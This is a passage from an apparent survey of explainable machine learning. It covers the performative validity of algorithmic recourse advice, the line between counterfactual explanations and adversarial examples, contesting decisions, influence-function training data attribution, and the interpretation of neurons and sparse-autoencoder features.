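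König, Fokkema and colleagues study this problem in general in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025). They call advice "performatively valid" if everyone who would be accepted by the original model after following it would also be accepted by the best model trained on the new data. This must hold however many of the new records come from people who followed the advice.

They prove that, without hidden common causes, advice can become invalid for only two reasons. The advice may change an effect of Y, as cough drops do, or effects of Y may influence who gets advice and what it is, even if the advice changes only causes of Y.

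Advice to change a cause can fail too, though less obviously than advice to change an effect. Suppose applicants' autonomy is spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, while people without a degree are active only if they are qualified. At first, 55 per cent of people with a degree are qualified, so a model with a threshold of 0.5 accepts everyone with a degree. It rejects people with neither a degree nor any GitHub activity, none of whom has autonomy above 0.55.

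If these people now earn degrees, only those with autonomy above 0.45 become qualified, which is 18 per cent of them. Once they make up a fifth of all degree holders, the qualified share falls to

0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.18 ≈ 0.48,

and the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree. A group estimate would have put the chance of improvement at 55 per cent, whereas an individual estimate would have given the correct figure of 18 per cent.

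Advice that changes only causes stays valid under either of two further conditions:

- The hidden influences on Y and its effects are drawn afresh before the next decision. For example, the weather may affect a psychiatric patient's mood on the day of an examination, but it will be different at the next one.
- The hidden influences stay the same, but they combine into a single quantity that one can work out from the observed features. This is the case when every variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise.

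Neither condition protects advice that changes effects, so counterfactual explanations and causal recourse have no such guarantee.

König and colleagues tested the methods in five simulated settings and one based on real college admissions data, again with ten runs each. One third of the records used for retraining came from people who had followed the advice. For counterfactual explanations and causal recourse, the acceptance rate fell by 79 to 98 percentage points in five of the six settings. In the remaining setting, which combined non-linear relationships with multiplicative noise, it fell by only 1 to 16 points. For improvement-focused recourse, the acceptance rate did not fall in any setting, even where the theory did not guarantee this.

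These figures show how badly advice can fail, but they don't measure how often it fails. König and colleagues deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, and assumed that every rejected person in the sample followed the advice. Even in the college setting, they used a causal model fitted to the data to estimate the results of following the advice, because no real applicants had received any.

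Real improvement may not be enough if places are limited. Jabbari (2026) points out in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* that when many applicants raise their scores, the score needed for a place can rise too, even if nobody retrains the model. Giving each applicant a personal target score can make the advice more reliable, but it requires more effort from them.

### Effort and causal knowledge

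In every row of the simulation table, improvement-focused recourse takes more effort than the alternatives. Applicants may reasonably prefer the easier advice if they trust the organisation to honour it. König and colleagues reply that an organisation which guarantees acceptance for gaming commits itself to decisions it knows are wrong, while without a guarantee, applicants may get nothing for their effort. They accept that gaming may be justified when a model is used for a morally questionable purpose.

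The organisation could also make gaming less attractive by changing the model. The hospital could give symptoms less weight, but its predictions would get worse, because symptoms are highly informative about infection. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) proposes designing the model and the advice together, so that people have reason to make real improvements and the model stays accurate after they do.

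All of this requires causal knowledge, which is rarely available. The minimum is a causal graph. Experts can sometimes draw one, but it is hard to check whether it omits hidden common causes. In hiring, it may not even be clear what the target Y is.

Karimi and colleagues prove that if an action affects other features, one generally can't guarantee a particular person's acceptance without knowing the true equations relating the features, however much data one has. They construct two sets of equations that make the same predictions for every observation and every possible experiment. For a person whose third feature is 0, one set implies that it would have stayed at 0 if the first feature had been different, while the other implies that it would have risen to its maximum. We couldn't find out which set is right even with a randomised trial, because nobody can observe the same person both with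 and without the change.

Causal recourse needs this kind of knowledge too, because it has to predict how an action will affect a person's other features. Counterfactual explanations need only the model, which is a large part of their appeal. They correctly identify which inputs would change Ŷ, but they can mislead people who treat them as advice.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. Researchers in computer security study these examples, and they find them by solving the same optimisation problem that others use to find counterfactual explanations:

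minimise d(x, x′) + λ × d′(f(x′), y*)

Here y* is the desired prediction, d′ measures how far the actual prediction is from y*, and λ sets the balance between getting that prediction and staying close to x. Some researchers concluded that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are the same thing under different names.

Freiesleben disagrees, because an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual is the nearest input with a different prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. A perfect image classifier would still have counterfactuals, since some picture of a 9 is the closest to a given picture of a 3, but it would have no adversarial examples. Freiesleben adds a smaller difference, that an adversarial example needs to be close to the original input but not the closest possible. A counterfactual used as an explanation has to be the closest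 because a needless change could be mistaken for a cause. If it also changed an applicant's sex, for instance, she might wrongly conclude that her sex had affected the decision.

When the original prediction was correct, an adversarial example therefore changes Ŷ but not Y. Freiesleben imagines a loan applicant who discovers that the model favours people with pets and claims to have two more than she does. She has changed X_in without changing X or Y. Cough drops do change the real person's symptoms, but also without changing Y.

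If the original prediction was wrong, the same change can correct it. About 5 per cent of the people turned away from the hospital have symptoms but no infection. When they take cough drops, the model then classifies them correctly, so their new inputs are not adversarial examples by Freiesleben's definition.

The definition also helps to explain why the same method produces sensible explanations for loan applications but mostly adversarial examples for photographs. There are far more possible images than training images, and images from different classes usually differ greatly. The nearest image with a different prediction is therefore probably unlike anything the model has learned from, and its prediction is probably wrong. Loan data have fewer features with simpler relationships, and researchers often restrict the search to realistic cases.

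### Contesting a decision

Some rejected applicants do not want advice, because they think the decision was wrong. König and colleagues describe a person refused entry to an event because the model associates their country of origin with a high risk of Covid. The association exists only because different countries used different vaccines. Improvement-focused recourse might recommend a vaccination, which would be good advice but would hide the reason for the refusal. The counterfactual explanation "your predicted risk would have been lower if you came from another country" is useless as advice, since nobody can change where they come from, but it shows the person a reason they can object to.

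When an applicant contests a decision, the explanandum is the model's prediction, Ŷ, and the explanans must include the inputs the model used. The explanation should therefore be faithful to the model and fairly complete. Advice to applicants should instead be selective and faithful to the causes of the actual outcome, Y.

More recent work is less optimistic about what such explanations can achieve. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines contesting as the counterpart of recourse. A person who seeks recourse accepts that the decision was correct and tries to change both Ŷ and Y, whereas someone who contests it maintains that Y was favourable all along, for example that they would have repaid the loan, and wants Ŷ to match it.

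An explanation of Ŷ alone seldom proves this. Suppose it shows that asking for a larger loan would have increased an applicant's chance of approval. That is a strange pattern for a model to have learned, and it suggests that some predictions for similar applicants are wrong. But the prediction for this applicant may still be right. Similarly, if a nearly identical applicant received a loan, the mistake may have been to approve that loan.

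Freiesleben and colleagues identify three stronger kinds of evidence:

- Other models with equally good support give the applicant a different prediction.
- The organisation has incorrect information about the applicant, and correcting it would change the decision.
- The model left out facts about the applicant that would overturn the decision.

Disagreement between models makes advice on changing the prediction Ŷ unreliable, but it can also be evidence for someone contesting a decision. Applicants cannot find most of this evidence themselves, however, because they have no access to the other models or the organisation's records.

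Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, also find counterfactual explanations inefficient for detecting errors in data or computation. They suggest letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals they choose themselves. An applicant told only that a higher income would have secured the loan could then enter a different postcode and see whether the decision changes.

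## Influence functions: explaining a prediction by the training data

The explanations in the earlier cases mostly take the trained model as given. They can show that the asthma term lowered a patient's pneumonia score, but not why the term is negative. Explaining that requires citing the training data D and finding which examples led the model to give this output. Researchers call this training data attribution. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) contrasts it with heat maps over the words of a text, which explain a prediction by the model's inputs.

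### Three ways to cite past cases

Suppose the pneumonia model gives a patient a 6 per cent risk of death. An explanation could cite the training records without which the score would have been different. It could instead show the doctor five similar patients for comparison. Or it could give the average patient's risk, about 11 per cent, as a baseline, much as Shapley values start from an average prediction.

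Only the records that shaped the model are causes of its output; the similar patients might have arrived at the hospital after training ended. The average depends on the reference population, so comparing the patient with people over 80 would change the explanation without changing the model. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) calls attribution "contributive" if it estimates what would have happened without a training example, and "corroborative" if it looks for matching text.

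The training examples most similar to an input can differ greatly from those that most influence the model's prediction for it. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and examined its prediction for an image of a 7. Some of the 7s in the training data had made the model less confident that this image was a 7. A search for the nearest images would have missed this harmful effect because it ignores how the model learns. For instance, examples that the model fits badly tend to influence it more.

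### Giving one example slightly more weight

The direct way to measure an example's effect is leave-one-out retraining, training the model again without that example. Doing this for every example in a large dataset would take far too long. Koh and Liang therefore adapted the influence function, a technique from robust statistics that estimates the result without retraining.

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z of a model with parameters θ, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over n examples. The gradient, ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The Hessian, H, is the table of second derivatives of the average loss, which measure how fast each entry of its gradient changes as each parameter changes, and so how sharply the average loss curves.

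Now give one example z a small extra weight ε and minimise

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Call the new minimum θ_ε. At θ̂ the gradient of the average loss was zero, so at θ_ε it is roughly H(θ_ε − θ̂). The gradient of the whole expression must be zero at the new minimum, which gives

H(θ_ε − θ̂) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0

θ_ε − θ̂ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Each example originally has a weight of 1/n, so removing z means setting ε = −1/n. The parameters then change by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂). To find the effect on a particular case, one multiplies this by the gradient of the loss on that case:

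change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The test loss compares the prediction with a label, and the choice of label is part of the explanandum. If the label is the true one, the result shows whether a training example helped the model predict correctly. *Explaining Black Box Predictions* uses the loss for the label that the model predicted, so its scores show which examples raised or lowered the model's confidence in that prediction, whether or not it was correct.

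### The mean of 1, 2 and 9

The smallest case is a model with one parameter θ, which is also its prediction for everybody. Let the training data be 1, 2 and 9, and let the loss on an example z be L = ½(z − θ)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ̂ = 4. The gradient for an example is θ − z, and the Hessian is 1.

For the 9, the gradient is 4 − 9 = −5, so the estimated effect of removing it is ⅓ × (−5) = −1.67. The actual effect is −2.5, because the fitted value falls from 4 to 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

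| Example removed | New mean | True change | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | +1.50 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 5.0 | +1.00 | +0.67 |
| 9 | 1.5 | −2.50 | −1.67 |

The estimates are too small because the formula uses the slope at the example's full weight and assumes that the slope stays the same down to zero. As the 9 loses weight, the other two numbers make up more of the total weight, so each further reduction moves the mean more. Each estimate is two-thirds of the true change, so the estimates still rank the examples correctly.

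For a mean of n numbers, the estimated effect of removing one is (n − 1)/n of the true change, an error of only 0.1 per cent with 1,000 examples. The error grows when one removes many examples together. If one removes half the data, the estimate is half of the true change. For this reason, Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add a second-order term when estimating the effect of a group, and they found that it improved the estimates for linear models.

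### Why the estimates do not match retraining

Koh and Liang's derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Logistic regression can meet both conditions, and for one such model, trained on handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched the results of leave-one-out retraining. They also tested a convolutional neural network, but after removing each example they continued training from the fitted parameters instead of starting from scratch.

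Later researchers found that estimates for neural networks often failed to predict the results of retraining, and some concluded that influence functions were "fragile". Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five differences between retraining and the estimate:

- Warm-start gap: retraining begins from the network's original starting parameters, whereas an influence function describes changes near the trained ones. A neural network has many minima, so the two starting points can lead to different models.
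- Proximity gap: in practice, people add a "damping" term to the Hessian so that they can invert it. This has the same effect as penalising the parameters for moving away from their trained values.
- Non-convergence gap: people usually stop training a network before it reaches a minimum, so further training would change it even if nobody removed an example.
- Linearisation error: the formula replaces a curve with a straight line, as in the example of the mean.
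- Solver error: the Hessian of a large network is too big to invert exactly, so software approximates the result.

The mean illustrates two of these. Suppose somebody stops training at 3.5, then removes the 2 and trains until the value reaches 5. The value changes by 1.5, but 0.5 of that would have happened with the 2 still in the data, and this 0.5 is the non-convergence gap. Damping does the opposite and holds the value back. If one starts from the fully trained model, removes the 9 from the data and adds a penalty of ½(θ − 4)², the new value is 3 instead of 1.5.

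Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen examples, one at a time, and measured how far each of the five differences moved the network's outputs on the training data. The table gives the average distances for some of their models. Since the models produce different kinds of output, the distances are comparable only within a row.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
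|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small network, pictures of clothes | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer language model, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

Linearisation and solver error make up about 5 per cent of the row's total in the language model and less than 1 per cent in the other networks. Nearly all of the mismatch therefore comes from the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps. Bae and colleagues call these "gaps" rather than "errors" because each is a difference between two legitimate questions about influence.

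### What they do approximate

If one accepts the three gaps as part of the question, the quantity left over is what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θˢ be the trained parameters, whether or not training reached a minimum. To find the PBRF for an example z, one starts from θˢ and minimises

(1/n) Σ D(f(xᵢ; θ), f(xᵢ; θˢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

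The first term, where D measures distance, penalises changes in the predictions for the training examples. The second rewards a worse fit to z. The last penalises changes in the parameters, with λ setting the strength of the damping. The result shows how the trained model would change if it partly unlearned z while its other predictions changed as little as possible.

For the mean of 1, 2 and 9 without damping, this procedure gives 1.5 when z is the 9, exactly as retraining does. For neural networks the two can be very different. Bae and colleagues compared the influence estimates with the actual changes in test loss for four convolutional networks trained on digits:

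| Network | Correlation with retraining from scratch | Correlation with further training | Correlation with PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The agreement with the PBRF is weaker for the order of the examples alone, with rank correlations between 0.52 and 0.99. In a separate test on small networks, Bae and colleagues continued the training twice, once with the example and once without it, and took the difference. This removes the effect of longer training, and the correlation with the influence estimates rose from 0.05–0.44 to 0.52–0.92.

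They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people had assumed. The difference hardly matters for some purposes, such as finding wrong labels. When they gave random labels to a tenth of the digits in a training set, checking the 20 per cent of examples with the highest PBRF scores found over 80 per cent of the wrong labels, and influence functions were similarly useful. But if a publisher asks whether a model would still reproduce an article had the developer trained it without that article, neither the PBRF nor an influence function that matches it can settle the question.

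### Many possible models from the same data

Training begins with random parameters and goes through the data in random batches, so retraining on the same data can produce a different model. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) reports that an example's effect therefore varies from run to run, even when measured by retraining, and recommends treating attribution scores as distributions.

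In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) make the distribution of outputs across possible training runs the explanandum. They ask how removing a training example would change that distribution. The answer depends on which feature of the distribution one compares. In a simple regression with artificial data, removing one point, x₃₀, changed the average prediction the most. Removing another, x₃₁, changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. Comparing only averages would have missed x₃₁, although it was largely responsible for keeping the runs in agreement.

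On this view, leave-one-out tests also go badly because variation between training runs can hide the effect of removing one record. Suppose that an applicant's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that removing one record changes the average by 0.001. It would take about 20,000 runs with the record and 20,000 without it for that change to be twice its standard error. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore describe leave-one-out retraining as noisy rather than broken. They also prove that, after long enough training and under certain conditions, influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through every step of the training. Their proof, unlike Koh and Liang's derivation, does not require a single minimum. Their experiments used networks and datasets small enough to make many runs practical.

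Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, go in the opposite direction and try to explain a single model. Let f(w) be the output after training with data weights w, and let f̂(w) be an attribution method's prediction of it. The expected squared error is

E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + Var(f(w)).

The variance comes from randomness in training, so knowing more about the data cannot reduce it. Ilyas and Engstrom remove it by fixing the initial parameters and the order of the data. They can then ask what that run would have produced if some examples had been given no weight. Their method, MAGIC, works backwards through every training step to calculate the exact derivative of the output with respect to each example's weight.

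To test MAGIC, they removed random sets of examples, retrained with the same random choices and compared the predicted and actual losses. The rank correlation between the two is called the linear datamodeling score (LDS), where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With 1 per cent of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 for an image classifier, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned (trained further) on instructions, it scored 0.97, while earlier methods scored no better than chance. Removing more data lowers the score because MAGIC still uses a linear approximation. MAGIC also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it must be rerun for every output to be explained.

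### Large language models

In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation of the Hessian called EK-FAC. They found that many of the most influential texts resembled the query in wording more than in meaning, although larger models drew on more abstract connections. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), the source of this summary, points out that such studies had not checked whether the texts contained what the model needed to learn.

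Sindlinger and colleagues ran that check on GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They removed every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical construction, or every sentence that supported a certain fact, and trained a second model on the rest. For each test case that only the model with the full data got right, they looked at the ten training sentences whose influence most strongly favoured the right answer over a wrong one.

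For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the top ten training sentences contained the same construction. The figure was 30 per cent for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", and at most 35 per cent for facts. In the model trained on Wikipedia, two-thirds of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things it connects, such as Paris but not France.

The remaining sentences may still have had an effect. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it may well help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the grammar examples without the construction were relevant in a similar way. Their test measures whether influential sentences also corroborate the output, and a sentence can contribute to an output without corroborating it. The facts are a less secure test than the grammar. Removing the supporting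 sentences lowered accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, so the models evidently got many of the answers from elsewhere.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this difficulty by fine-tuning the language model Qwen3.5-4B on facts they had invented. EK-FAC recovered about 70 per cent of the right documents when one document taught each fact, and 45 per cent when 50 did. Another method, TRAK, fell from about 90 per cent to below 10, while a plain text search did well throughout.

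Some of this decline would be expected even with a correct leave-one-out score. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. *LMD3* (2024) points out that much of this research tacitly assumes that a small part of the training data is responsible for a behaviour. When this assumption is false, the explanans has to be a group of training examples.

Yu and colleagues also found a more technical cause. The usual loss for a word that the model predicts with probability p has a gradient proportional to 1 − p. If the model has learned a fact and gives the key word a probability of 0.99, that word contributes only a hundredth of what it otherwise would, and the rest of the document outweighs it. Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], which removes the factor 1 − p, and counted only the highest-scoring words in each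 document. Together the changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. On a separate benchmark, the new loss also improved predictions of what happened after retraining, by a factor of up to 4.9. The retraining result matters more for a causal explanation, because a search engine can also find the document that states a fact.

Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC on training language models from scratch, a much longer process. They trained models with 86 and 152 million parameters on web text and arithmetic, and evaluated them on problems such as "take 7, add 45, then multiply by 3". Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the calculation for the smaller model produced numbers too large for the computer to represent in 44.7 per cent of cases. Capping the numbers prevented this, but the LDS was only about 0.2. Over stretches of 100 steps, MAGIC predicted the effects of removing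 data well, with scores of 0.86 to 0.99 for the larger model.

When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the training algorithm, the rankings of the same blocks of text were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. But the same kinds of text still mattered. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. In a further experiment with three seeds, the model solved none of 200 problems after all the worked examples were removed, compared with 148 after the same amount of random data was removed. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them for the format as well as the arithmetic.

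### This model, a retrained model or the training procedure

For a model with a single minimum, such as logistic regression with suitable settings, it makes little difference which of these one sets out to explain. Retraining always leads back to nearly the same place. For neural networks they come apart:

| Explanandum | What stays the same | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| This model's output, and how it would respond to a small change | The trained parameters, as a starting point | Ordinary influence functions |
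| The output of a model retrained without the example | The initial parameters and the order of the data | MAGIC |
| What the training procedure tends to produce | Only the procedure | Distributional attribution, or removing whole groups over several runs |

Ordinary influence functions therefore explain this model's output only in the limited sense of the PBRF, and they do not reliably show what a retrained network would output. A developer looking for wrong labels can still use them, but someone deciding which data to collect for the next model needs to know about the training procedure. Even then, an explanation of past training is an uncertain guide. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) warns that the most influential examples so far may not be the best ones to train on next. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded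 only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting a language model's data.

The pneumonia project is a clear case of a tendency, because different learning methods picked up the same asthma pattern. The patient records as a group explain this pattern, and no single record would have made much difference. Other predictions are specific to one training run. If a bank's model rejects an applicant whom most models trained on the same data would have accepted, the shared data cannot explain the difference, and the explanans is the random seed.

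## An image-classifier unit that responds to cats, cars and bees

Nobody decides in advance what each internal unit of a neural network will do, so researchers try to explain the units after training. They often discuss unit 55 in the mixed4e layer of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Freiesleben and colleagues show three pictures that each activate it: a cat's head, a car's body and a bee.

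Researchers can ask why such a unit becomes active or how it affects the classification. In the first case, the unit's activity, A, is the explanandum and the model inputs X_in are the explanans, so researchers vary the picture and record A. In the second, A is the explanans and the prediction Ŷ is the explanandum, so they switch the unit off, written do(A = 0), and see how the prediction changes.

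A tiny invented network shows how much the answers can differ. Unit A outputs 1 for cats and for cars, unit B outputs 1 for cars only, and the network's "cat" score is A − B.

| Picture | A | B | Cat score | Cat score after do(A = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recognises cats perfectly, although unit A has the same value for cats and cars, because unit B cancels the response to cars, much as a suppressor variable cancels noise. Someone would need to know about B, as well as which pictures activate A, to work out that A's function is to help recognise cats.

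### Finding what makes a unit active

The simplest method is to run a large collection of pictures through the network, sort them by the unit's activity and look for something the top few have in common. The result depends on the collection. If it contains thousands of cats and hardly any bees, the top twenty pictures may all be of cats. They may also share something irrelevant, such as the sofas the cats are sitting on.

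Activation maximisation, the main technique of what researchers call feature visualisation, generates a picture instead. It starts from some image x, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect A, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises A, and repeats this many times:

x ← x + η ∇ₓA(x)

Here η is the size of each step. In principle this separates the cat from the sofa, because it changes the image only in ways that affect the unit. But Freiesleben and König point out that the results are extremely sensitive to the starting image, so a single run on a unit like 55 might produce something like a cat and no trace of a car. They add that a picture with wing-like shapes does not prove that the unit represents wings, because the picture probably also contains small shapes that the unit responds to but people overlook. These pictures are also unlike any photograph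 in the training data.

Network dissection scores a unit against a list of concepts. It needs pictures in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept. The researcher marks the areas where the unit is highly active and calculates how well they overlap with the areas marked "cat":

overlap score = (area in both) / (area in either)

Suppose the unit is highly active on 10,000 pixels, people marked 12,000 pixels as cat, and 4,000 pixels are in both groups. The score is 4,000/18,000, or 0.22. If no other concept on the list scores higher, the unit is labelled a cat unit, even though 60 per cent of the pixels on which it is highly active are not marked as cat. It could not be labelled a bee unit if nobody had marked any bees. Freiesleben and König remark that the overlap between units and concepts is "far less impressive than one would think".

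The newest approach is to have a language model write a description. OpenAI's 2023 study *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, did this for the neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. The more capable GPT-4 read passages of text together with a neuron's activity on each word, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. Using only the description, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activity on each word of a passage. The description's score measured how closely the predicted activity followed the real activity.

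An invented example with five words shows what such a score can hide:

| | The | cat | slept | near | cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted from "mentions of cats" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the rows is 0.79, which looks good, but the description leaves out cars. Most of GPT-2's neurons scored badly even on this kind of test. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the project found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

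Descriptions have improved a great deal since then. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Goodfire, AI agents experimented on neurons of the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B before describing them. Another model that saw only a description could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. However, the test compared such passages with random text, and telling them apart is fairly easy when the neuron responds to something rare. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

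In a further test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which made the language model's predictions worse, and then put back the activity that a model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The test gives more weight to activity that matters to the rest of the network, but it does not check whether the description covers what the neuron does, because putting the right activity back restores the neuron's effect, whatever that effect is.

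### Switching units off

Freiesleben and König think researchers too readily assume that a unit which responds to a concept also functions as that concept in the network's calculations. They write that if a bird classifier has a unit that responds to wings, removing that unit changes the predictions for birds with different wings only marginally or not at all. Freiesleben and colleagues make the same point about "concept" units in general, and cite Gale and colleagues (2020) and Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) as evidence.

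One reason is that many networks are trained with dropout, which randomly switches units off so that the network does not come to rely on any one of them. Freiesleben and König also doubt that networks need human concepts. People share concepts partly because they have to communicate, whereas a classifier only has to produce the right labels and can often do so by using a shortcut.

But the wing unit may still play a role even if removing it has no effect, because a second unit may do the same job, like the second positive test in the alarm example. Dropout encourages this kind of duplication. Testing for it requires removing several units together.

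In language models, it is possible to study a neuron's effect more directly. Each neuron in the relevant layers has a fixed list of numbers, w, and adds

A × w

to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. The text determines A, but w is always the same. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, translated these lists into words with the J-lens, a tool that estimates how small changes at one layer affect later ones, averaged over many positions in many texts. The average can be misleading. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute mostly noise, and they built an improved version that largely discards them.

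One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both on questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel, which is traditionally attributed to John. These inputs seem as unrelated as those that activate unit 55, but the neuron's effect is simply to make the model more likely to output "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John.

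Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of those neurons have something to do with the fact. This fits better with the idea that neurons duplicate each other's work than with the idea that they do nothing.

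There is also evidence that changing single neurons can have the expected effect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap steered a model's behaviour using individual neurons and found that this worked about as well as methods that require special training. Neurons usually did worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap chose the neurons by what they add to the output as well as by what activates them, so the steering results do not show that one can predict a neuron's effect from its activity alone.

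### From neurons to learned features

By 2023 many researchers had stopped trying to describe single neurons. They call a unit like 55 polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network has more concepts to represent than it has units, so it represents each concept by a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) therefore define a learned feature as a direction in the space of a network's activity, which means a fixed set of proportions between the units' activations.

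A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to find such directions. It approximates the activity h of a whole layer as a sum of learned directions dᵢ, each multiplied by a strength fᵢ that is zero or positive:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

There are usually many more directions than units. Training minimises

‖h − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where the first term penalises a poor approximation and the second penalises the use of many directions at once. The number λ sets the balance between them.

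A layer with only two units could have three learned directions: car = (1, 0), cat = (0.6, 0.8) and bee = (0.6, −0.8). The first unit would respond to all three, like unit 55, but the two units together would distinguish them. If the activity were (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder would detect a cat.

Now suppose a picture contains both a cat and a bee. The activity is (0.6, 0.8) + (0.6, −0.8) = (1.2, 0), the same as for a car with a strength of 1.2. The penalty is 2λ for a cat and a bee but 1.2λ for a car, so the autoencoder encodes the picture as a car. It is reliable only if cats and bees rarely appear together and, more generally, if few concepts are present at a time.

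Switching to learned features changes the explanandum. Unit 55 is part of the classifier, but the strength of a "cat" feature is a number in a second model fitted to the classifier. A different λ or a different number of directions would give different features. Researchers still have to find out what makes each feature active, usually by looking at the examples that activate it most.

The second model can leave out a lot. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing a layer's activity in a language model with a sparse autoencoder's approximation of it. The model's predictions typically became as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The autoencoders of the time were therefore missing information that the language models used.

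Cammarata, who helped discover some of the best-known polysemantic units, argued in October 2026 that the field had misread the evidence, and that the confusing units in InceptionV1 came from ordinary design faults and weak tools. After some standard design improvements that left the network's size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100 per cent of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately.

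Many of the exceptions may be less arbitrary than they look. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it responded to unrelated things. Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as a single thing. A cat, a car and a bee could still have something in common that matters to the later layers.

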